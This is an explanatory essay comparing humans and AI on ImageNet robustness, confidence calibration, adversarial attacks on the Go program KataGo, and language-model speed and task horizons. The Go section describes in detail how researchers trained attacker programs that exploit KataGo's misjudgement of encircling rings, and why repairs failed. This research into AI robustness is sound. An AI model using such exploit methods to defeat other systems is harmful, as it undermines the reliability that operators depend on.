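If the new photographs were harder for everyone, people should do worse on them too. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested this with five of the paper's authors. They practised for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience. They then labelled 2,000 shuffled images, half from the original set and half from the new one.

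The team compared the five people with 72 networks. Each person and network gave one answer per image, and an answer was correct if it named anything in the picture that belonged to one of the categories. Under this rule, "desk" is not marked wrong when a photograph shows a desk and a keyboard but its official label is "keyboard".

| Accuracy | All original images | All new images | Original images of objects | New images of objects |
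|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Weakest person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Best person on the original images | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Each person's accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between the original images and the new photographs, while the best network lost 5.9 points on the new ones. The new photographs were harder for networks but not for people. On them, the best network made about three times as many errors as the best person on the original images. It was still sensitive to this mild distribution shift after training on a billion Instagram pictures.

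People had the most trouble with animals. Only ten images were misclassified by all five people, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on the same 27 images, mostly of objects, including a cup and a nail. On images of objects, even the least accurate person did better than the best network.

Three of the five people had seen the test images while preparing the labels, which could have helped them, although they then stayed away from the data for six months. The other two had never seen the images, and on the new set they beat the best network by 5 and 7 points. A more important limitation is that the labellers had no deadline. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each image and up to 40 minutes on the hardest. They were also motivated and had a reference guide, so the result doesn't show how well people recognise images at a glance.

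### Errors in the official labels

Small differences in ImageNet scores mean little because many of the official labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the images that researchers normally use to compare networks and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect. A third of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% fit none of the 1,000 categories.

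If a similar share of the contest's test images was mislabelled, the 2017 winner could only have reached its 2.25% error rate by including the wrong label among its guesses for at least four-fifths of those images. Networks can learn to repeat labelling mistakes because their training images were labelled by the same process.

Volkov and colleagues found some evidence of this when they scored models against the corrected labels. Accuracy rose by at most 1.2% for networks trained on labelled images, but by 5% to 6% for multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures. The language models had probably given many correct answers that were counted as wrong under the old labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had also collected new labels, in *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, and found that recent networks had improved much less than their official scores suggested.

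### Distorted images

Researchers can test unfamiliar inputs in a more controlled way by gradually distorting the same picture with noise, blur or other effects. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber compared people with three well-known networks on twelve types of distortion, using about 83,000 human answers. People did better on nearly all of them. Networks trained on one type of distortion beat people on that type but did very poorly on others. For instance, training on black and white specks did not prepare a network for evenly spread grey noise.

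Three years later the results had largely reversed. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. The networks were ahead on 12 sets and people on five: sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred images and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The largest gains came from training on more images, up to 940 million, rather than from new network designs.

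However, the people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that cut short further processing in the brain. The researchers did this to make a fair comparison with networks that process each image in a single pass, and they acknowledge that people might do better with more time. In Shankar and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people could take as long as they liked.

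Networks now train on enormous collections of pictures from the web, which already include noisy and blurred ones, so a good score on such distortions may show only that the network has seen them before. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that are unlikely to appear online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of smaller photographs, and another covers it with patches from other images. Nineteen people looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 broad categories.

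The best of 58 networks beat the best person by a wide margin on images distorted with stickers, overlaid geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The two scored about the same on mosaics, digital glitches and pictures cut into bent vertical lines, although people beat every network on the most severe version of the lines. The longer viewing time makes it harder to attribute the networks' lead to people being rushed.

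The comparison uses the best network for each distortion, so it doesn't show that any particular network is reliable. One large network scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures but 45.2% on mosaics and 24.6% on pictures with stickers. After training on the same types of distortion, it scored 80.6% on mosaics and 67.4% on pictures with stickers, so the pictures still contained enough information to recognise many of the objects. Li and colleagues suspect that networks use the background as a clue, which is useful in a test but risky if an object appears somewhere unusual.

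They report that the distortions were also challenging for two multimodal language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models date from 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models. The gap on artificial distortions has closed for the best networks, at least when people have only a few seconds. People were clearly ahead on new ImageNet photographs in 2020, but the gap may have narrowed since then.

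### Equal scores, different mistakes

A network and a person can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Researchers measure the overlap with error consistency, written κ (kappa). Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and κ compares their agreement with what chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

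κ is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Karpathy and GoogLeNet agreed on 92.1% of the 1,500 contest images. Two observers with their error rates would agree on about 88.8% by chance, so κ is about 0.3. Karpathy got about 76 images wrong and GoogLeNet about 102, but there were only 30 images that both got wrong.

Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and networks, the same range as in earlier work. Networks had become more accurate, but their mistakes had not become much more like people's. This difference can be useful because people and networks can catch each other's errors, but it also makes a network's failures harder for people to predict.

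Networks trained to resist tampered images show a similar mismatch. Adversarial training shows a network images with tiny changes designed to fool it, so that it learns to ignore those changes. Some researchers hoped that this would also make its judgements more human. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, 2026) tested 17 such networks on images designed to make other networks disagree. On average, the networks gave the same answer as a person 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed 81.3% of the time. The images were unusually difficult, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher.

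### How a network states its confidence

An image network first calculates a score for each category. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If z₁ to z_K are the scores for K categories, the share for category k is:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The largest share is the network's confidence in its answer. For example, scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox become shares of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to all three would leave the shares unchanged.

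Softmax always divides 100% among the available categories, so it has no output for an image that fits none of them. A network trained only on handwritten digits must divide its confidence among the digits even when the image shows a letter. In one experiment, such a network classified letters as digits with an average confidence of 82%.

Training can also make a network overconfident about familiar images. The training score improves when the network gives the correct category more confidence, even if that category is already its top answer. The network can therefore become more confident without getting any more answers right.

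Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. Researchers sort a network's answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, such as 60% to 70%. They compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin, then average the differences, giving more weight to larger bins:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

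Suppose a network gives 100 answers. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 95%, and 54 (90%) are right. For the other 40, its average confidence is 70%, and 22 (55%) are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 percentage points.

A low ECE applies only to images like those in the test. Suppose the best network in Recht and colleagues' study had been perfectly calibrated on the original photographs, with an average confidence of 82.9%. If its confidence had stayed the same on the new photographs, where its accuracy was 72.2%, it would have been overconfident by 10.7 points. Its actual confidence might have fallen somewhat, but perhaps by less than its accuracy did.

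### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that many networks become more certain as an input becomes less like their training data, when they should become less certain. A ReLU, or rectifier, is a component that outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The Microsoft network of 2015 used a variant of it.

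The proof follows an input as it moves away from zero in a straight line, as if someone kept multiplying every pixel value in an image by a larger number:

1. Each ReLU is either off or passing its input on. As long as none of them switches, every category's score is a linear function of the input, meaning a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixel values.
2. A switch takes the input into a different region, with different weights. The number of regions is finite, and each is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave a region and come back to it. Beyond some distance, the input therefore stays in one region for good.
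3. In that final region, each score changes at a constant rate as the input moves outwards. One category's score almost always rises fastest relative to the others, so its lead grows in proportion to distance.
4. Softmax depends on the gaps between scores, so confidence in that category approaches 100%.

With two categories and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance from the boundary between them, confidence at distance d is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5d)). This is 62% at distance 1, 92% at distance 5 and 99.3% at distance 10. Confidence rises only because the input is further from the boundary, even though it looks no more like the images the network was trained on.

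The theorem has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, meaning that it follows a linear formula within each region. This includes networks that combine ReLUs with standard convolutional layers and pooling, but not transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear.
- No two categories may have exactly the same weights in the final region, or the gap between their scores would never grow. Hein and colleagues consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.
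- The result holds for almost every direction, with rare exceptions where two categories tie for the fastest rise.
- The input must be able to grow without limit.

Images do not meet the last condition, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white, so the theorem does not prove that a network will be certain about any real picture. To test how much protection this limit gives, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until a network was 99.9% confident, then cut every pixel back to the permitted range. The four networks they tried were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

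Overconfidence was milder on real pictures. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on new pictures from that set. On photographs of house numbers, where every answer it could give was wrong, its average confidence was still 80.0%.

Hein and colleagues also analysed an older design that does not behave this way, the radial basis function network, which compares an input with stored training examples. Each example's influence fades with distance, so when an input is far from all of them, the scores for every category approach zero and confidence is spread evenly across the categories. The researchers consider finding a similar guarantee for modern networks an important open problem.

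### Correcting confidence after training

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by a constant T before applying softmax. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test images. If T is 2, a lead of 5 becomes 2.5 and confidence falls from 99.3% to 92.4%. The method takes almost no compute and never changes the top answer, so accuracy stays the same. But when confidence falls, a system that hands over any case below a fixed confidence will hand over more cases.

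This correction slows the rise in confidence far from the data but doesn't stop it. With T at 2, the lead in the earlier example grows by 0.25 per unit instead of 0.5, so confidence reaches 99.3% at distance 20 instead of 10. A value of T that works on familiar images also may not work when the images change, such as when a breast clinic switches scanners.

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks. If two networks each give 99% confidence to different answers, the average is close to 50% for each, which is a useful warning. An ensemble can still answer every case, but running five networks takes about five times as much computing. The average also gives no warning when the networks agree on a wrong answer. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that even networks with very different designs tended to fail on the same images. In Shankar and colleagues' test, all 72 networks failed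 on 27 of the 2,000 images, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector tries to recognise an unfamiliar input before the system acts on the network's answer. The simplest kind, described in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), accepts an image if the network's confidence is above a threshold. Hein and colleagues tried to improve this method by training networks to have low confidence on random noise and on the most misleading variations of it they could find.

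The table shows how often the CIFAR-10 network accepted unfamiliar images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. A perfect detector would accept no unfamiliar images.

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted after ordinary training | Accepted after noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 81.8% | 0% |
| House numbers | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Classrooms | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| Other everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 71.5% | 71.1% |

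The extra training did not reduce accuracy on familiar images. It worked very well on noise and house numbers but made little difference for classrooms or everyday objects. Unfamiliar scenes and objects like these are a more realistic danger than random noise, because a camera is more likely to capture them. The theorem still applies after noise training, because the network is still piecewise linear. The experiments used small networks and are several years old, so the exact rates do not apply to current models.

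Even a good detector reduces coverage, the share of cases that the system answers itself. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 images are house numbers and the rest are familiar. At the threshold in the table, the network with noise training would correctly reject 88 of the house numbers but also reject 495 familiar images. About 85% of the images it passed to a person would be ones it was trained to handle.

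### Abstaining, and human overconfidence

A system can also abstain when it is uncertain about a familiar kind of image, but this does not prevent confident errors, such as those in Hein and colleagues' theorem on inputs far from the training data.

People's hesitation is a fairly good guide to their mistakes. Shankar and colleagues separately analysed the images that labellers took a median of one minute or less to label, about three-quarters of the total. On the new photographs, the least accurate labeller's error rate fell from 8.9% on all images to 2.5% on these quick ones, while the best network's fell only from 10.4% to 7.7%. If a clinic or factory passed on the slower images, it would remove about four-fifths of that labeller's errors but less than half of the network's. The network's own confidence might be a better guide to its errors, but the study did not test it.

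Psychologists have long known that people are overconfident too, especially on hard questions. Karpathy made 18 of his errors on images from the ImageNet contest because he didn't know that the right category existed. Someone in that position may choose another category without any sense of doubt, though the study did not record how sure people felt. The contest's organisers also describe how a labeller could wrongly rule out a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, because the dog in the picture was brown and all 13 examples were black. A network that had seen too few examples could make the same kind of mistake.

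Reznik asked people how confident they were and compared their ratings with the strength of the networks' predictions. The correlation was positive but weak for the two convolutional networks in that analysis. A person supervising such a network therefore cannot assume that it will give low-confidence predictions for images that look difficult to a human.

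## Go: a superhuman player that loses to strange positions

Image networks can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar pictures, and an opponent can cause such mistakes on purpose. Researchers caused similar mistakes in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. They trained a second program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though a human novice could beat the second program. Several repairs made KataGo harder to beat this way, but new versions of the attack still won many games.

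### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how his program KataGo learned the game only by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time to a tree. Each addition is a visit. To decide where to explore next, it follows the moves with the highest score:

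score = V + α × P × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average estimate for the positions explored after the move, and P is the probability the network gives to the move. N is the number of visits to the current position and everything after it, n is the number of those visits that followed this move, and α sets how widely the search explores. For the opponent's moves, the search uses the same formula from the opponent's side. After the search, KataGo generally plays the move it has explored most.

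The second term is a bonus for moves the search has hardly tried. With α set to 1, an untried move with a probability of 1% has a bonus of 0.1 after about 100 visits to the position, but a move with a probability of 0.1% needs about 10,000. Search can therefore correct the network's mistakes, but it does so slowly if the network gives the important moves a low probability.

### How strong is it?

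KataGo and the best professionals haven't played enough games against each other to measure the gap in strength directly. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated it through an older program, ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. They assumed that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, although 20 wins only support a win rate of about 83% or more. They then used games between programs to compare ELF's strength with KataGo's.

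Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Without search, KataGo plays like a weak professional. With 512 visits per move, its rating is about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. That lead of about 655 points gives KataGo an expected win rate of about 98%.

This calculation assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The gap is so large that KataGo is very probably superhuman against ordinary opponents even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. But the assumption fails for the program that Wang and colleagues trained.

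### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained only its opponent, unlike in self-play, where both sides improve together. The attacker had access to the outputs of KataGo's network for any position, but not to its weights, and used those outputs to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so the team started it against early, weak versions. As the attacker began to win, they moved it on to stronger versions and later let KataGo search more.

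A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attack exploited this. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of a sample of these games. The team then added a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,600 test games. But passing is sometimes the best move, so the rule created a new weakness, and another attacker learned to set up positions where passing was best.

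Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with the passing rule, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The table shows the new attacker's results against KataGo without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

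The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 84%, so the attacker's true win rate is probably still above half. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, while the attacker used only 600 visits.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of its own stones. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, then captures it, which usually decides the game. In one game the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any time before move 189, and even someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way to do it.

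In games it went on to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, when nothing could save the ring, so a safeguard that requested help when confidence fell would have come too late.

Wu suspects that information travels round the ring inside the network, which has no way to detect when that information is back where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as much safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing one or two stones to break a ring. This barely changed the real state of the game but drastically altered KataGo's evaluation. The test shows that the ring matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties more than once.

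### Humans who beat KataGo, and humans who beat the attacker

One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on KGS, an online Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other players have since beaten several leading Go programs with the same method.

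The attacker plays badly. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Yet its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo under the Elo formula. A single rating can't describe its strength, because it beats KataGo but loses to people KataGo would easily beat.

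The attacker won less often against programs it had not trained against, taking 6.1% of games from Leela Zero and 3.5% from ELF OpenGo. Those rates are still high for a player at a beginner's level, but most of its success depended on practice against KataGo. The human expert adapted better and beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu tried the most direct repair, which was to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions he had picked by hand from the attacker's games. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

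Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other repairs.

| Program attacked | Type of attack | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of training on attack positions | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| The same version | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, after more such training | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
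| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| The same version | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| New program with a different network design | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones, predicting that it would take one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal, and the attacker rescued a group that had seemed dead. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack and the table's first ring attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games, and the ring attack won 3% at 4,096 visits. A newly trained attacker then won 75% of games with a larger ring.

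For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo learned to beat all the attackers it had trained against, but not the next one. The new rings looked only slightly different from the old ones to a human. The repair also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, because the original version won 66% of games against the repaired one when both used 4,096 visits.

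The separately trained attacker won most games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help it. The nine rounds therefore gave partial protection, at least for a program with enough time to search. But the developers had to find each attack before they could train against it, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

The third repair used a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points step by step, and this might explain why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the new program just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to an attacker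 trained against it, even with twice as many visits.

A program can therefore have this weakness without convolution. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, suggests that self-play may cause it, since a program that only plays copies of itself may rarely see such positions. But the transformer had less than 2% of the training that KataGo had received by May 2024, so a larger one might do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite a program that combines the two designs. Other researchers found it more robust but still vulnerable.

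These tests did not include the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to every later version.

### What more thinking time can fix

More search clearly helps. A Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

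But after the attacker trained against deeper search, it set traps that took longer to close. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move when given a billion visits.

The search gathers misleading evidence in these positions because it relies on the same network to suggest moves and to judge the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe at every step, extra visits mostly repeat the mistake until the search happens to reach the capture. More computation per move therefore trades speed for accuracy, but no practical amount has removed the errors.

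### Does the weakness matter if nobody looks for it?

Large rings are very uncommon in normal games. Players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who exploited the weakness before they did. The weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a practice partner or an analysis of an ordinary game.

A high average win rate can hide a weakness that few opponents exploit. Suppose KataGo wins 99.9% of games against ordinary opponents and 2.7% against people who use the ring attack. If one opponent in 100,000 uses the attack, KataGo's average falls by less than 0.001 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 games has about a 90% chance of including no such opponent. KataGo's worst-case win rate, against the most damaging opponent, would still be 2.7% or lower, and no average against ordinary opponents can rule that out.

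The rarity of these positions doesn't protect a program from an opponent who wants to win, because the opponent helps choose the positions. Finding the attack took a lot of computing, but a person could then copy it from game records. *Adversarial policies in Go* also describes an attack that is difficult for humans to learn and needs more precision as KataGo searches more. A frozen program can't learn from a defeat, whereas a person who lost a ring of stones would probably watch for the same trick in the next game.

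Tseng and colleagues propose judging a program's worst-case play against human skill. They call a program "human-robust" if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently do much better. None of the repaired programs meets this standard. An amateur could stop the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time, and the gift attack by not offering the stones.

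It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust system, because the best programs are far stronger than people, each turn allows only a limited set of moves and the rules define exactly who has won. But an attacker in Go can play a huge number of practice games against a frozen copy of the program at no risk, which is harder to do against a car or a hospital's software. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The experiments are strong evidence that high average skill does not guarantee good worst-case performance, but they do not show how easily someone could find a similar weakness in another system.

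## Language models at work: speed, reliability and unfamiliar tasks

A language model can generate more text before it answers, much as KataGo can search longer before it moves. This often improves the answer, but in games that keep running while the model reasons, the answer tends to come too late. Given enough time, the best models can complete some programming tasks that take an expert two working days, though much less reliably than short ones. Developers who use these models write far more code but release only moderately more software. In unfamiliar games that wait for the player, the best AI score rose from almost zero to over 60% within a six-month period in 2026.

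### Reasoning takes time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model generates working text before its answer, in which it can break a problem into steps, try out an answer and correct mistakes. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model can build on intermediate results, much as a person does with notes on paper.

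A language model's delay grows in proportion to the length of the reasoning text it generates. Wen, Ye and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025). At that speed, 1,000 tokens of reasoning take 47 seconds. At 64 tokens per second, a more typical speed in 2026, they take about 16 seconds.

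More reasoning doesn't always help, even without a deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, on 1,200 artificial decisions. Reasoning cut the model's regret (how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones) from 0.268 to 0.057. A higher reasoning setting brought no detectable further gain but raised the delay on the slowest 1% of answers from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

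### When the game does not wait

Most tests of language models pause while the model generates its answer, so they don't show how slow reasoning hurts performance. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built 100 small computer games that they could run at normal speed, slow down or pause. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys that keep moving. The models saw only screenshots and acted only through a mouse and keyboard. The table shows how many games GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, completed at the highest difficulty.

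| Speed of the game | Low reasoning effort | Highest reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused until the model acts | 58% | 75% |

The games were the same in every row, so slow responses caused most of the failures at normal speed. Extra reasoning added 17 percentage points when the game paused for a response and one point when it didn't. Speed was not the only problem, since Astra still failed a quarter of the paused games.

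One of the researchers played 20 of the games for the first time, at normal speed, and completed nine (45%). Astra reached a similar rate, 48%, only when the games ran 16 times slower. A single person who helped design the test is a weak human benchmark, but the gap between 45% and 9% is too large to be luck.

People outperform language models on some timed tasks and do worse on others. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 people with 12 models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. People completed 72.0% of the games, compared with 31.7% for the best model. On the web tasks, the model Astra completed 52.2% and people completed 7.3%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the models every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, which helped people in the games. The web tasks came with detailed instructions, which a model can process much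 faster than a person can read them. The models also received a list of the buttons they could press, so the comparison somewhat favours them.

A model can miss a deadline that it has mentioned in its own reasoning. In the board game Gomoku, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned that it had ten seconds to move, then checked the coordinates repeatedly and answered after 12.5 seconds. Tang and colleagues had another AI system sort the failures by cause. It attributed 19% of them to poorly timed reasoning and another 13% to acting when the model should have waited, or waiting when it should have acted. Faster processing alone would not fix that 13%.

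### Small fast models against large slow ones

Developers can shorten the delay by using a smaller model, which needs less computation per token but usually makes worse decisions. They can also compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested both methods in simulated share trading and the fighting game Street Fighter. In the table, "mixed" compression stores some parts of the model with 8 bits per weight and others with 4.

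| Task | Model size and compression | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion weights, none | 1,302 ms | 17.2% gain in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion weights, mixed | 713 ms | 26.5% gain |
| Trading | 7 billion weights, none | 619 ms | 3.3% loss |
| Trading | 7 billion weights, mixed | 386 ms | 7.3% loss |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion weights, mixed | 354 ms | Rating of 2.3 |
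| Street Fighter | 3 billion weights, mixed | 195 ms | Rating of 6.0 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion weights, 8-bit | 142 ms | Rating of −1.3 |

Speed helped the large trading model because it let the model make good trades at better prices. The small model lost more money when it ran faster because its trades were bad. In Street Fighter, a medium-sized model won because simple moves at the right time were usually good enough. The smallest model gained nothing from its extra speed because the game accepts only about five actions per second.

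The trading profits are weak evidence about real markets, because the simulation covers two shares on one day in August 2024 and sets prices by a formula that rewards faster responses. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all faced the same prices and rules.

The best model size also depends on how long the model has to wait for responses. *Timely Machine* (2026) gave models of different sizes the same time limit in a game called Detective. When the game responded instantly, a model with 8 billion weights beat models with 14 and 32 billion because it could take more turns. When responses were slow, every model got about the same number of turns and the largest did best. Models with 4 billion weights or fewer did worse in both conditions.

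A small network built for a narrow task may do it better than a language model. *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026) compared language models with a network of 1.3 million weights built for the shooting game Doom. The small network took 29 milliseconds per decision and scored ten kills in ten episodes, while the best language model took 1.1 seconds and scored five. The language models tested are fairly old, and the small network can only play Doom.

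### Combining fast and slow decisions

Wen and colleagues paired a slow language model, which reasoned at length, with a fast one, which used the slow model's unfinished reasoning to choose a move in time. They tested the pair in three simple games, scored from 0 to 1. When they cut the time per move from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, the slow model's score alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while the pair's fell only from 0.90 to 0.58. On harder games, the fast model's score alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15, and the pair's from 0.88 to 0.50.

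The "real time" limits in this experiment were very generous. At 0.047 seconds per token, generating 4,000 tokens takes more than three minutes, and the test with an actual clock allowed six minutes per move. The results show that the two kinds of reasoning complement each other, but not that the pair could play at human speed.

Training can make language models respond much faster. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on versions of Snake and Frogger. After training in games that waited for its moves, the model lost at least 97% of its reward when the time per move was cut from 400 tokens to 50, which is under a second at 64 tokens per second. The team then trained it in games that kept running, giving it new observations while it reasoned and gradually tightening the time limit. That version lost 18% on the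 kinds of task it had practised and 31% on new ones. At least in simple games, slow answers are therefore partly a result of how a model is trained.

A model can also write a program to do the part of a task that needs fast reactions. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed this, Astra completed 31% of the games at normal speed instead of 9%. In the game with the moving keys, its program found and clicked each key within 200 milliseconds, slightly faster than an average person presses a button after seeing a flash. This works only if the model can work out in advance what the program should look for.

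### How long a task can a model complete?

Many work tasks don't need a response within seconds, so reliability matters more than reaction speed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures reliability with the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% horizon is the task length at which a model should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 16 hours.

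Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR times experts on each task, runs each model about eight times per task and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time an expert needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a success rate of 50%.

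In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about three hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, k would be about 0.83. The curve would then give a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task, and the chance would reach 99% only for tasks of under four minutes. The four-minute figure is a long extrapolation, and failures on very short tasks may follow a different pattern. Still, it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance on work where one failure in ten is too many.

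METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. If the estimate depended on five tasks of equal length, with k at 0.83, solving three of them instead of two would multiply the horizon by about 2.7. The values also shifted somewhat when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January, though generally within the earlier margins of error.

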